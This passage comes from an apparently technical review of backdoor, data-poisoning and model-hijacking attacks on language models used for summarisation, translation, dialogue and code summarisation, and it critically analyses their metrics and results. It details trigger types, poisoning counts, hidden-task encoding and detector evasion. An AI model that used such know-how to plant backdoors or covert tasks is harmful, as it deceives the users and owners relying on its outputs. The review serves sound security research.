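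Other researchers also check clean inputs. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on chat models, reports ASR with and without the trigger, and *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports a false trigger rate.

### Tuning capacity and trigger length

Jiang and colleagues tested summarisation on XSum and on BillSum, a collection of US Congressional bills with summaries, rather than on CNN/DailyMail. BillSum has 18,949 training pairs and 3,269 test pairs. For XSum, they used 56,670 training pairs and 11,334 test pairs. Their model was T5-small, which has about 60 million parameters, less than half as many as BART-base.

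The target output was a medical passage unrelated to the articles, and the target phrases were rare medical terms from that passage. The main triggers were sentences about the planet Mars. The 2024 experiments used poisoning rates from 1% to 10%.

In the 2024 paper, the victim adapts T5-small by prefix-tuning. This method freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added values, called virtual tokens, which the model processes ahead of the article at every layer. Using more virtual tokens adds trainable values, which gives the model more capacity to learn the task and the backdoor.

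At a poisoning rate of 5%, with the Mars sentences at the start of each bill, P-Target Match on BillSum rose from about 20% with 20 virtual tokens to nearly 100% with more than 40. Clean ROUGE-1 stayed between 43 and 46 (0.43 to 0.46 on the paper's 0-to-1 scale), and C-Target Match was almost zero at the larger numbers of tokens. Testing only one number of virtual tokens could therefore have shown either a weak attack or a nearly perfect one, with little difference in clean ROUGE.

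Every model in this narrow range was poisoned, so the range does not show that poisoning left clean quality unchanged. In the 2023 paper, an unpoisoned T5-small with 50 virtual tokens scored 49.0 on BillSum, at least three points above the models in the range. The comparison is rough because the 2023 models trained for 20 passes over the data instead of 10.

A single rare word, a type of trigger that works well against classifiers, had almost no success on BillSum, but its false activation rate exceeded 10% with more than 40 virtual tokens. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model failed to distinguish triggered from clean inputs. However, the medical terms appeared more often without the trigger than with it. That cannot be the whole explanation, then, because a model that ignored the trigger would produce the terms about equally often in both cases.

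Clean ROUGE-1 was also lower with the single word than with the Mars sentences. This makes sense because the target output replaces the whole summary and the medical passage shares few words with any bill. Unpoisoned BillSum summaries scored only 9 on ROUGE-1 against it. If a clean summary's score fell from 46 to about 9 each time the passage appeared, a false activation rate of 10% would lower the average by nearly four points. ROUGE can therefore help detect frequent leaks of this kind.

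To study trigger length, the researchers used the ratio

$$R=\frac{\text{tokens in the trigger}}{\text{average tokens in an input}}$$

For the BillSum trigger, $R$ was about 3.4%. The trigger was a rare word repeated to reach this length, and shorter versions were as little as a quarter as long. At every poisoning rate, the shortest trigger had the lowest success, the highest false activation rate and the lowest clean ROUGE-1. The longest was best for the attacker on all three measures.

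These measures improved together, whereas summaries from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's spun models often became more positive in tone but worse in quality. The measures possibly improved together because a longer trigger makes triggered and clean inputs easier to tell apart. A model that cannot distinguish them will make mistakes on both. At equal length, the repeated word worked about as well as the Mars sentences on both summarisation datasets, though a filter caught it more often.

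A trigger can be short. Chen and colleagues used a single name, which would make up only about 0.13% of an average CNN/DailyMail article, and it was enough to trigger the backdoor in BART.

### Training every parameter instead of a prefix

The 2023 paper compares prefix-tuning, using 50 virtual tokens, with full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's parameters. Each figure below is an average of three training runs. Success is Target Match on triggered inputs, and false activation is Target Match on clean inputs. The clean ROUGE-1 scores are for models trained with the trigger at the start.

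| Dataset and method | Poisoning rate | ROUGE-1, clean | Success, trigger at start | Success, random position | False activation, random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BillSum, prefix | none | 49.03 | 0.00% | n/a | n/a |
| | 1% | 46.25 | 98.49% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| | 5% | 46.17 | 99.57% | 50.75% | 4.49% |
| | 10% | 45.68 | 99.74% | 63.23% | 4.36% |
| BillSum, full | none | 54.64 | 0.00% | n/a | n/a |
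| | 1% | 53.65 | 99.86% | 3.82% | 0.05% |
| | 5% | 53.61 | 100.00% | 67.73% | 0.28% |
| | 10% | 53.60 | 100.00% | 65.77% | 1.30% |
| XSum, prefix | none | 27.12 | 0.00% | n/a | n/a |
| | 1% | 26.02 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| | 5% | 26.09 | 99.88% | 97.25% | 0.10% |
| | 10% | 26.02 | 99.95% | 97.24% | 0.15% |
| XSum, full | none | 32.57 | 0.00% | n/a | n/a |
| | 1% | 29.81 | 99.91% | 97.24% | 0.00% |
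| | 5% | 29.83 | 99.99% | 97.25% | 0.00% |
| | 10% | 29.66 | 100.00% | 97.14% | 0.03% |

Poisoning 1% of the XSum training set takes about 570 pairs, almost the same number as in Chen and colleagues' largest attack on BART. Those pairs produced a nearly perfect backdoor with full fine-tuning but none with prefix-tuning. The false activation rate never exceeded 0.34% in these settings when the trigger was at the start.

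The single rare word also worked under full fine-tuning. At a poisoning rate of 10% on BillSum, triggered summaries scored 100 on ROUGE-1 against the target output, compared with 12 under prefix-tuning. The 2024 paper's conclusion that such triggers are ineffective for generated text seems too broad, because its experiments covered only prefix-tuning.

Prefix-tuning can be easier to poison than full fine-tuning. When GPT-2 continued Wikipedia text, with a 5% poisoning rate and the trigger at the start, Target Match was 97.63% under prefix-tuning and 3.55% under full fine-tuning. The two methods also used very different learning rates, so the number of trainable parameters may not explain the whole gap.

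#### Triggers that the model may not have seen

At 5% and 10%, attack success on XSum with a random trigger position was between 97.1% and 97.3% for every tuning method. On BillSum, success with full fine-tuning levelled off at about two thirds. Truncation is a likely explanation. If the software cut off long inputs, it would have removed some triggers before they reached the model, and more of them on BillSum if more of its documents exceeded the limit.

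Another result fits this explanation. When the researchers split the trigger into three pieces and scattered them through each bill, success under full fine-tuning was 84% at the 5% poisoning rate and 92% at 10%. With the pieces spread out, at least one would usually have remained after the bill was cut.

Truncation could also explain the false activations. If truncation removed the trigger from a training article, the article would look clean but still have the medical passage as its summary, so the model would learn to write the passage for some clean articles. Reporting success only for inputs whose trigger survived truncation would test this.

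#### Variation between runs

The result of a single training run can also be misleading. On BillSum, with prefix-tuning, 5% poisoning and the trigger at a random position, the average success rate was 50.75%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The false activation rate was 4.49%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. With the trigger at the start, the standard deviation for success was below 0.1 points. Results may therefore vary much more between training runs when an attack works only some of the time than when it nearly always works.

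#### A drop in ROUGE without a backdoor

Clean ROUGE-1 fell much further than in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the largest fall was 0.13 points. On XSum with full fine-tuning, the score fell by 2.8 points at a 1% poisoning rate and by 2.9 at 10%. Jiang and colleagues call their attacks' effect on clean performance marginal, but a gain of this size would be large for a new summarisation system.

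The backdoor probably did not cause all of this loss. Poisoning ten times as many pairs barely increased it. With prefix-tuning on XSum, clean ROUGE-1 fell by 1.1 points both at 1% poisoning, where the attack failed completely, and at 10%, where it nearly always worked. The unpoisoned models may have differed from the poisoned ones in some other part of their training. Retraining with the same number of altered pairs but harmless summaries would help separate these effects.

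### Partial matches in practice

An average Target Match of 50% could mean that half the summaries contain every phrase or that every summary contains half of them. The 2023 paper also reports an ASR that distinguishes these cases, counting a triggered summary as successful if its ROUGE-1 score against the target output is above 80. In the BillSum setting with 50.75% Target Match, this ASR was 50.69%, so almost every output must have been either the full medical passage or an ordinary summary.

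That agreement depends on the target output replacing the whole summary. An output with a false label before a real summary could fail the ROUGE cut-off every time, and a model that mixed the attacker's content with its own could produce many partial matches. Publishing how many summaries contain none, some and all of the phrases would avoid this problem.

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging by counting an output as successful if it contains at least one target term. It applies the same search to unrelated tasks and calls the result the spillover rate. The search matches whole words, so a short term does not match part of a longer one. Requiring only one term gives a true success rate, but longer lists of terms make a chance match more likely.

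### Phrases that are common, unknown or absent

Target Match works well for the medical passage partly because unpoisoned models never wrote its terms on XSum or BillSum. On CNN/DailyMail, a health story might mention "seizures", one of the words in the passage. The researcher would have to choose other phrases or measure how often an unpoisoned model uses the passage's terms.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) take the second approach with chat models trained to mention a company, a politician or a political issue. They ignore repeated mentions within an answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* later used their attack success and stealth scores.

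The target can also greatly affect attack success. With the same training method and poisoning rate, Fu and colleagues measured an attack success of 86 percentage points for Llama-3-8B when the target was "Trump" but only 6 when it was "Tesla". Jiang and colleagues used one medical passage throughout, so their success rates may not hold for other targets.

The researcher also needs to know the phrases in advance. Someone who planted the backdoor knows them, but an outside user who suspects that a model has a backdoor does not know what to search for. Even with the right list, an exact search misses rewording, such as "kidney failure" in place of "renal insufficiency".

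Some backdoors have no target phrase to count. Li and colleagues trained models to write longer summaries when the trigger was present, and measured an inflation rate, which is the average word count with the trigger divided by the same model's average without it. On CNN/DailyMail, the rate was 1.6 to 2.3 for poisoned models. In unpoisoned models, the trigger changed summary length by less than 7%.

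### From T5-small to larger models

T5-small is much smaller than the models people now use for summaries, so its results may not carry over to them. Experiments on other tasks do not suggest that size alone protects a model. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to insert chosen terms whenever they performed a particular writing task, without any trigger. With ten poisoned examples alongside 1,000 clean ones, 11 of the models exceeded 70% success in their most vulnerable setting, while average spillover was 0.47%. They found no consistent relationship between model size and attack success.

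Fu and colleagues also found large differences between models that size does not explain. Averaged over four targets, attack success was 54 points for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and less than 1 point for a 9-billion-parameter Yi model. Neither benchmark tests summarisation with a trigger, so it remains unknown how well Jiang and colleagues' attacks would work on a large summariser.

Target Match would be easy to use on CNN/DailyMail because its search needs no reference summaries, but truncation could again remove some randomly placed triggers.

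## Hiding a classification task inside a CNN/DailyMail summariser

An attacker may want to use the summariser to answer a question, rather than to plant an insult or a flattering tone for other people to read. In *Two-in-One*, Si, Backes and colleagues (2023) poisoned a CNN/DailyMail summariser so that it also classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker submits a review, receives what looks like a summary, and infers the classification from its wording.

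Si and colleagues call the attack Ditto. It is a form of model hijacking, which Salem, Backes and Zhang first demonstrated on image classifiers in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (2021). The hijacker gets a classifier that somebody else pays to run, and the model's owner may take the blame if the hidden task is illegal or unethical.

### Reading the answer from common words

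The attacker divides very common words, such as "an", "its" and "on", into one group for positive reviews and one for negative. The hijacked summariser tends to use more words from the group that matches the review. To read the answer, the attacker adds up a weight for every such word in the summary and picks the group with the larger total. The weight of a word $w$ is

$$F_w=1-\frac{\text{occurrences of }w}{\text{occurrences of all the common words}}$$

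with both counts taken from summaries that the attacker collected beforehand. A word that accounts for 10% of the occurrences has a weight of 0.9, and a very rare one has a weight close to 1. The weights differ so little that the method is nearly a plain count, and they matter mainly when the two groups are almost level.

The type of text seems to act as a trigger, although Si and colleagues describe the attack as having none because the attacker does not alter the review. In one experiment, they trained a model on two sets of film reviews, single sentences from SST-2 and full reviews from IMDB, and swapped the meanings of the two word groups between the sets. Accuracy was only one to three points lower than when the meanings were the same in both sets. When they used both versions of the meanings on SST-2 alone, accuracy fell to 49.3%. The model must therefore have recognised which set a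 review came from.

Anyone else who asks the model to summarise a film review may also get a coded summary. In the image attack, Salem and colleagues disguised the inputs for the hidden task. Without the disguise, the hijacked classifiers recognised handwritten digits about 10% of the time, which is the rate for guessing among ten digits. Ditto has no such protection against accidental use.

### Accuracy as a success rate

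Si and colleagues define ASR as accuracy on the hidden task. For comparison, they fine-tuned BART openly as a classifier on each set of reviews.

| Hidden task | Test items | Hijacked summariser | Openly trained BART | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (review sentences) | 872 | 89.68% | 94.38% | 4.70 |
| IMDB (full reviews) | 25,000 | 92.66% | 95.49% | 2.83 |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different accuracies: 89.79% on SST-2, a difference of one sentence (783 correct instead of 782), and 92.44% on IMDB, a difference of 55 reviews.

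The openly trained classifier is a fairer baseline than zero because an attacker with enough labelled reviews to poison the summariser could have trained a classifier on them. The gap between their accuracies is what the attacker gives up by hiding the task in somebody else's model. On SST-2, the 95% Wilson interval is 87.5% to 91.5% for the summariser and 92.6% to 95.7% for BART, so the choice of test sentences is unlikely to explain the gap. Si and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

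Part of the gap may come from training one model for two tasks, and part from disguising the answer. Salem and colleagues could separate these effects because they also hijacked image classifiers without disguise. Disguise lowered performance by half a point when they hid digit recognition in a classifier of everyday objects, but by 14.3 points when they used the same method to hide a face-classification task. The equivalent test for Ditto would be a summariser that openly writes "positive" or "negative" when it receives a review.

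### Why 90% here is not 90% for a keyword

Salem and colleagues regard a backdoor as a special case of hijacking, in which the hidden task is to give every triggered input the same label. Chen and colleagues' one-word attack fits this description, with an offensive word in place of the label. Nearly all of its 90.3% ASR is due to the attack.

With Ditto, the attacker's count nearly always produces an answer, whatever the summary contains. Even random answers would score about 50% on IMDB, as Maas, Daly and colleagues note in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (2011), because they built the dataset from equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. They also left out neutral reviews, which makes the task easier.

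A chance correction removes the successes that guessing would produce. Suppose a model knows the answer for a share $k$ of the items and guesses on the rest, with probability $c$ of being right. Its accuracy is

$$a=k+(1-k)\,c\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

*MuseBench* (2026) uses this formula for multiple-choice questions with different numbers of options. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes a similar correction that makes tasks with different guessing rates comparable on a language model leaderboard. The share of possible gain for spun summaries uses the same calculation, but with the unpoisoned model's score as the baseline.

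For SST-2, the corrected score is (0.8968 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 79.4%. SST-2 is not perfectly balanced, and *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (2021) reports that always choosing the more common label scores 50.9%. Using that baseline lowers the corrected score to 79.0%. The keyword attack's baseline is close to zero, so the correction hardly changes its score of 90.3%.

Si and colleagues also hid classification tasks in an English–German translator and in GPT-2, which continues a text. The table applies the correction to all their results for text generators, assuming that the classes in each task are equally common.

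| Model and hidden task | Classes | Accuracy | Corrected | Openly trained BART, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser, SST-2 | 2 | 89.68% | 79.4% | 88.8% |
| Summariser, IMDB | 2 | 92.66% | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| Translator, SST-2 | 2 | 84.63% | 69.3% | 88.8% |
| Translator, QNLI (matching questions to answers) | 2 | 82.26% | 64.5% | 84.0% |
| Translator, TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 3 | 55.34% | 33.0% | 53.7% |
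| Translator, AGnews (news topics) | 4 | 93.30% | 91.1% | 93.5% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 2 | 67.48% | 35.0% | 88.8% |

The correction doubles every gap on a two-class task, so the summariser is 9.4 points behind BART on SST-2 instead of 4.7. It also changes some comparisons between attacks. For example, GPT-2's 67.48% and the translator's 55.34% on tweets are almost equal after correction. In *Vera Verto*, Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024) hid the task of classifying Yelp reviews by star rating in image classifiers. Their lowest accuracy was about 65%. With five equally common ratings, that is 56% after correction, well above GPT-2's 35%.

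Guessing may not be quite the right baseline for Ditto. Lists of common words usually include "not" and "no", and Maas and colleagues kept such words in their vocabulary because they help indicate sentiment. Even without an attack, the attacker's count might therefore be right more than half the time if "not" fell in the negative group, or less than half if it fell in the positive group. Si and colleagues could have measured this by applying the count to an unpoisoned model's summaries of the same reviews. In the weakest versions of the translation attack, accuracy was between 49% and 53%, which suggests the true baseline is close to 50%.

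### A hidden task needs far more poisoned data

Chen and colleagues needed about 57 poisoned pairs to reach an attack success rate of around 61%, and 574 to reach 90%. Si and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples only in the translator, with SST-2 as the hidden task.

| Poisoned examples | Accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6,345 | 52.87% | 5.7% |
| 15,863 | 61.35% | 22.7% |
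| 31,725 | 75.80% | 51.6% |
| 63,450 | 84.63% | 69.3% |

With 6,345 examples, the attack's measured success rate is above 50%, but the Wilson interval runs from 49.5% to 56.2%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The model has to learn both to judge sentiment and to express that judgement in a code, which is much harder than learning to write one word after one name.

The paper gives the largest poisoning rate as 0.0139%, apparently because it prints a fraction as a percentage. The translator had about 4.5 million clean training pairs, so 63,450 poisoned pairs are about 1.4%. The error affects the paper's conclusion that an attacker can plant several hidden tasks by poisoning less than 1% of the data. Si and colleagues planted three tasks together, using 229,065 training examples in total, or 4.8% of the combined data.

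Poisoning rates are higher still for the summariser because CNN/DailyMail is much smaller. If the researchers used every training review, as they did for the translator, the rate was about 18% for SST-2 and 8% for IMDB, compared with at most 0.2% in the BART keyword experiments.

Such a large addition would be easy to notice in the training data, even though each review is genuine. SST-2 items average 9.4 words, while Si and colleagues give an average of 692 for CNN/DailyMail articles. A publisher who sorted the training articles from shortest to longest would find tens of thousands of film-review fragments at the top. IMDB reviews average 234 words and would stand out less.

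### Clean quality on news

On clean news articles, the two hijacked summarisers scored almost the same as an unpoisoned BART-base.

| Summariser | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 40.39 | 18.14 | 28.23 |
| Hijacked for SST-2 | 40.47 | 18.02 | 28.24 |
| Hijacked for IMDB | 40.40 | 18.05 | 28.18 |

The largest fall is 0.12 points, on ROUGE-2, despite far more poisoned data than in the keyword attack.

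These scores are harder to compare with other papers' results. Si and colleagues say their test set has 13,368 articles, which is the size of the standard validation set, so they may have scored the models on that instead. Their ROUGE-L is also about 12 points below their ROUGE-1, whereas the difference for See and colleagues' summariser was 3 points. This may be because some programs calculate ROUGE-L over the whole summary and others sentence by sentence.

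The false activation rate would need a new definition here. Nearly every news summary contains words from both groups, so searching for them would not reveal false activations. A researcher could instead check whether the hijacked model uses words from the two groups in different proportions from the unpoisoned model on the same news articles. Si and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### How natural the coded summaries look

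The evidence on naturalness for the summariser consists of examples, a plot and a detector test. The examples are altered summaries from the poisoned training data, not output from the hijacked model. One changes "his future wife, who becomes his slave" to "his then wife, whom becomes an slave". Another ends with "customs few they ever tried with". Si and colleagues argue that small grammatical errors are common in web text and would not alarm the model's owner. But these summaries have several errors per sentence, and a person who read a few would probably notice.

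The plot shows the numerical representations of the original and altered summaries in two dimensions. In similar plots for the translator, original and altered texts are mixed together, and Si and colleagues conclude that automatic detection would be hard. That does not follow, because reducing the representations to two dimensions discards most of the information a detector could use.

They measured output quality directly only for the translator, using BLEU to compare its output on hidden-task inputs with Google Translate's. When they altered the training translations more heavily, accuracy on SST-2 rose from 52.98% to 88.76%, while this BLEU score fell from 41.88 to 14.88. BLEU on ordinary benchmark sentences stayed between 28.1 and 28.3 throughout. The paper does not report the equivalent measure for coded summaries, which would be ROUGE on film reviews.

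The detector, ONION, measures how much removing each word improves a text's fluency. Si and colleagues ran it on 1,000 original news summaries and 1,000 altered IMDB summaries. At the strictest threshold for raising an alarm, it flagged 88.2% of the altered summaries and 39.7% of the originals. At the next threshold, it flagged all the altered summaries and 50.6% of the originals.

Si and colleagues conclude that Ditto can bypass current defences, since the filter also discards so much clean data. Their case is stronger for translation, where the strictest threshold flagged 77.2% of altered sentences and 51.1% of originals. For summaries, a publisher willing to lose half the training set could remove nearly all the poison. If the filter misses none of 1,000 altered summaries, the Wilson upper limit for its miss rate is 0.38%, or about 100 of the 25,000 IMDB reviews. That is far fewer than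 the 6,345 examples from which the translator learned almost nothing. About 142,000 clean news pairs would remain, but Si and colleagues did not test the performance of a summariser trained on those.

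## BLEU and false activation in translation, dialogue and code summarisation

Si and colleagues used BLEU to judge the quality of a hijacked translation model's output. BLEU can also measure attack success if researchers compare triggered outputs with the attacker's intended text. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* uses it for both purposes, in English–German translation and dialogue.

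### One score for clean quality and attack success

Training in these experiments looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\lambda\sum_{\text{clean}}\log P_\theta(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{\text{triggered}}\log P_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

where $y$ is the ordinary output for a clean input $x$, and $y'$ is the malicious output for a triggered input $x'$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the clean pairs count. Both terms are sums, so the amount of poisoned data acts as a second weight. With $\lambda=0.5$ and one poisoned pair for every hundred clean ones, the second sum has only a hundredth as many terms.

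The experiments use all the clean data and vary the number of poisoned pairs added, up to one for every two clean pairs (a poisoning rate of 33%). The table gives BLEU scores for attacks that insert a trigger word at a random position. IWSLT and WMT are translation datasets with 153,000 and 3.9 million clean training pairs. The dialogue data comes from film and television subtitles.

| Dataset and input | No poisoned pairs | 1 per 100 clean pairs | 5 per 100 | 10 per 100 | 50 per 100 |
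|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT, clean | 28.78 | 28.74 | 28.55 | 28.49 | 28.31 |
| IWSLT, triggered | 0 | 90.19 | 98.76 | 99.12 | 100 |
| WMT, clean | 27.3 | 27.1 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| WMT, triggered | 0 | 97.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Dialogue, clean | 1.86 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| Dialogue, triggered | 0 | 0.27 | 1.58 | 2.65 | 4.13 |

Three less conspicuous attacks gave similar results. The largest fall in clean BLEU on IWSLT was 0.68 points.

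In translation, the malicious output is always the same four-word sentence. BLEU suits a fixed target like this because an exact copy scores 100 and an ordinary translation scores close to zero. The attacker wants one particular wording, so it does not matter here that BLEU penalises good paraphrases, which is the usual complaint about the metric.

However, a BLEU score of 90 does not mean that 90% of attacks succeeded. The translation scores come from SacreBLEU, a standard program that pools the counts of matching word sequences over the whole test set. An ordinary IWSLT translation has about 20 words, so each failed attack adds many more unmatched words than a successful one adds matched words. Suppose that half the outputs are exactly the four-word target and half are unrelated 20-word translations. Only 4 in every 24 words and 1 in every 18 four-word sequences then match, and the pooled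 BLEU score is 10.6.

| Outputs that are exactly the target | Pooled BLEU |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10.6 |
| 90% | 50.6 |
| 95% | 67.9 |
| 99% | 91.5 |
| 100% | 100 |

On these assumptions, the IWSLT score of 90.19 corresponds to a success rate of nearly 99%, with the trigger failing about once in 80 inputs. But a model that wrote the target every time, and added one stray word to it in 21% of cases, would get the same score. Counting how many outputs match the target exactly, and how many contain it, would distinguish the two cases.

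A low score can also understate how often an attack succeeds. The paper's best defence reduced the triggered score on IWSLT from 100 to 1.4, but by the same calculation, about one triggered input in ten could still have produced the malicious sentence. The paper also reports that the defence identified the trigger word in 98% of triggered sentences, which is easier to interpret.

### Why the dialogue scores are so low

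The malicious replies in the dialogue experiments are real subtitle lines that contain at least one word from a hate-speech dictionary. They vary, with 134,436 different ones in the training data and 1,831 in the 2,000 test conversations.

In dialogue, the triggered BLEU score was 4.13, far below the 100 for translation but more than twice the 1.86 that the unpoisoned model scored on ordinary conversation. Both dialogue scores are low because people can answer a remark in many ways, and a model rarely chooses the wording in the test set. A chatbot could therefore answer every triggered message with an insult and still score close to zero if its insults differed from the reference ones.

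Searching the replies for words from the dictionary would be a better test, since those words made the references malicious. The same search on clean conversations would give a false activation rate. The paper reports neither count, so it is hard to explain why clean BLEU fell by a third, from 1.86 to 1.25, when it fell by less than 2% in translation. The model may have given offensive replies in clean conversations, or its ordinary replies may have become worse.

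### Small BLEU losses in code summarisation

A code summariser describes a function, a short self-contained piece of a program, usually in one sentence. A backdoored summariser might describe harmful code as harmless, and a programmer who relied on the summary might accept the code.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, tested three models on Python functions, with 300,000 training examples and a poisoning rate of 5%. Their attack, AFRAIDOOR, changes variable names as its trigger, and the changes differ from function to function. They compared it with two earlier attacks that insert a line of code that never runs, one using the same line every time and the other varying it according to a template. The target output was an 11-word sentence about loading data from a disk, and only an exact match counted as success. AFRAIDOOR's ASR on code summaries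 was between 93.78% and 98.53%, while both earlier attacks reached 100%.

| Model | BLEU, unpoisoned | Change, AFRAIDOOR | Change, fixed line | Change, template line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 17.50 | −0.71 | −0.31 | −0.40 |
| PLBART | 18.35 | −0.36 | −0.18 | −0.41 |
| CodeT5 | 18.61 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Yang and colleagues report an average loss of 0.18 BLEU points on clean inputs across all three attacks and two tasks, code summarisation and predicting a function's name. For code summarisation alone, the average loss was 0.27 points, and the loss for AFRAIDOOR was 0.34.

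They compared AFRAIDOOR's losses with those of the two earlier attacks using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks paired differences by size. The p-values were 0.43 for the fixed line and 0.24 for the template, so there is no good evidence that AFRAIDOOR damages clean quality more. But each comparison had only six pairs of results, so the test could not have produced a p-value below 0.03 even if every difference had pointed the same way.

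Yang and colleagues also conclude that the attacks have no statistically significant effect on clean performance, but their tests do not show this because they compare the attacks with one another rather than with no change. In the table above, eight of the nine poisoned models scored below their unpoisoned versions. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. But the three results for each model share one unpoisoned baseline, so a single lucky training run for that baseline could make all three attacks look harmful.

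Another of their results suggests that much of the largest loss was due to chance. They filtered the AFRAIDOOR training data and retrained CodeBERT. The filter missed most of the poisoned examples, and the attack still succeeded on 96.35% of triggered inputs, but clean BLEU rose from 16.79 to 17.38, almost back to the unpoisoned score. Because the backdoor remained, it probably did not cause most of the original 0.71-point drop.

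Readers might not notice losses of this size. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) cites research on code summaries in which differences of less than two points did not reliably predict human judgement. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022) found that other measures agree with human ratings of individual summaries better than BLEU does.

BLEU also has several variants, and *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) examines how they affect code-summary scores. Some variants use smoothing. Without it, a summary with no four-word matches scores zero, as the bridge summary did. A difference of 0.18 points between two papers could easily come from the choice of variant.

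### Exact matches on triggered and clean functions

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, measured false activation as well as success. (The conference version of this study is *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*.) They fine-tuned CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART on Java functions, normally 10,000 of them, and tested on another 10,000. Both rates come from one formula:

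$$\text{Rate}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{I}\{M(x)=\tau\}$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's summary of function $x$, and the indicator is 1 only if that summary exactly matches the attacker's sentence $\tau$. The result is the ASR on triggered functions and the false trigger rate on clean ones.

Unlike Target Match, this formula does not count partial matches. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) uses a looser test for code summaries, counting any output that contains a specified word, so the same model could have a higher ASR in that paper. Exact matching can also understate false activation, because it would miss a summary of a clean input that contained the attacker's whole sentence plus one extra word.

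At poisoning rates below 1%, false trigger rates were under 0.2% for CodeT5 and under 0.1% for CodeT5+. They peaked at 1.2% and 0.7%, respectively, when the poisoning rate was 10% and a language model had written a different trigger for each function. At its peak, CodeT5 gave the attacker's sentence for about 120 of the 10,000 clean functions. Wang and colleagues suggest that varied triggers are more likely to resemble something in a clean function. ASR was already above 99% at poisoning rates of 0.5% to 1%, so poisoning more of the data mostly added false activations.

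The unpoisoned models scored 19.3, 19.2 and 18.3 on smoothed BLEU. Wang and colleagues discuss a poisoned model's BLEU only when it falls by more than 5%, or about one point. The losses in the AFRAIDOOR experiments would have been too small to meet that threshold.

### Twenty poisoned examples

With 10,000 training functions, ASR was zero at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or one poisoned example. At 0.1%, or ten examples, it exceeded 80% in all but one combination of model and trigger. Because these counts are so small, Wang and colleagues also tested 20 poisoned examples in much larger training sets. They chose 20 because half the code repositories in their dataset contribute at least that many functions, so one compromised repository could supply them all.

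The results below are for a fixed line of code as the trigger.

| Training examples | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | ASR, CodeT5 | ASR, CodeT5+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.08% | 51.4% | over 90% |
| 200,000 | 20 | 0.01% | over 70% | over 60% |
| 300,000 | 20 | 0.0067% | 82.9% | 61.1% |
| 454,451 | 20 | 0.0044% | 2.16% | 2.94% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that 20 poisoned examples among 454,451 are enough to introduce a backdoor. Even an ASR of 2.16%, about 216 of 10,000 triggered functions, indicates a backdoor, because an unpoisoned model would almost never write the exact target sentence. But the backdoor is weak. The highest ASR with the full training set was 14.1%, for CodeT5 with the template trigger, and one combination had no successes. The ASR of more than 80% comes from the training set of 300,000. PLBART had an ASR of zero with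 20 poisoned examples in every training set of 100,000 or more.

The poisoning rate alone is a poor basis for comparing attacks. A rate of 0.01% produced no successful attacks in the small training set but a strong backdoor in the set of 200,000. For CodeT5, a rate of 0.0067% in a large set worked better than a rate 12 times higher in a small one.

This affects the translation results too. At a ratio of one poisoned pair per hundred clean ones, the triggered score was 97.1 on WMT, with about 39,000 poisoned pairs, and 90.19 on IWSLT, with only 1,530. The higher score on WMT therefore doesn't by itself show that WMT is easier to attack.

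The number of poisoned examples does not determine ASR on its own either. With the number fixed at 20, CodeT5's ASR fell from 82.9% to 2.16% when the training set grew by half. Some of that drop may be chance, because with the template trigger, CodeT5's ASR rose from about 10% at 250,000 training examples to 51.8% at 300,000, and extra clean data is unlikely to have caused that rise.

#### How many examples other attacks need

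In other experiments, the number of poisoned examples usually matters more than the rate, but the number needed varies widely. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, 100 times as much clean data made little difference. They note that many earlier papers report the poisoning rate without the number. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 poisoned examples for fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), average ASR rose from 31.1% with 15 poisoned examples to 72.8% with 20.

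In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a hidden behaviour in AI agents over 161 training runs, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, regardless of the amount of clean data. Near this threshold, four runs that differed only in random seed had ASRs from 23% to 99.7%.

False activation depended on the balance between clean and poisoned data. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors activated on at most 2% of clean inputs. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 did.

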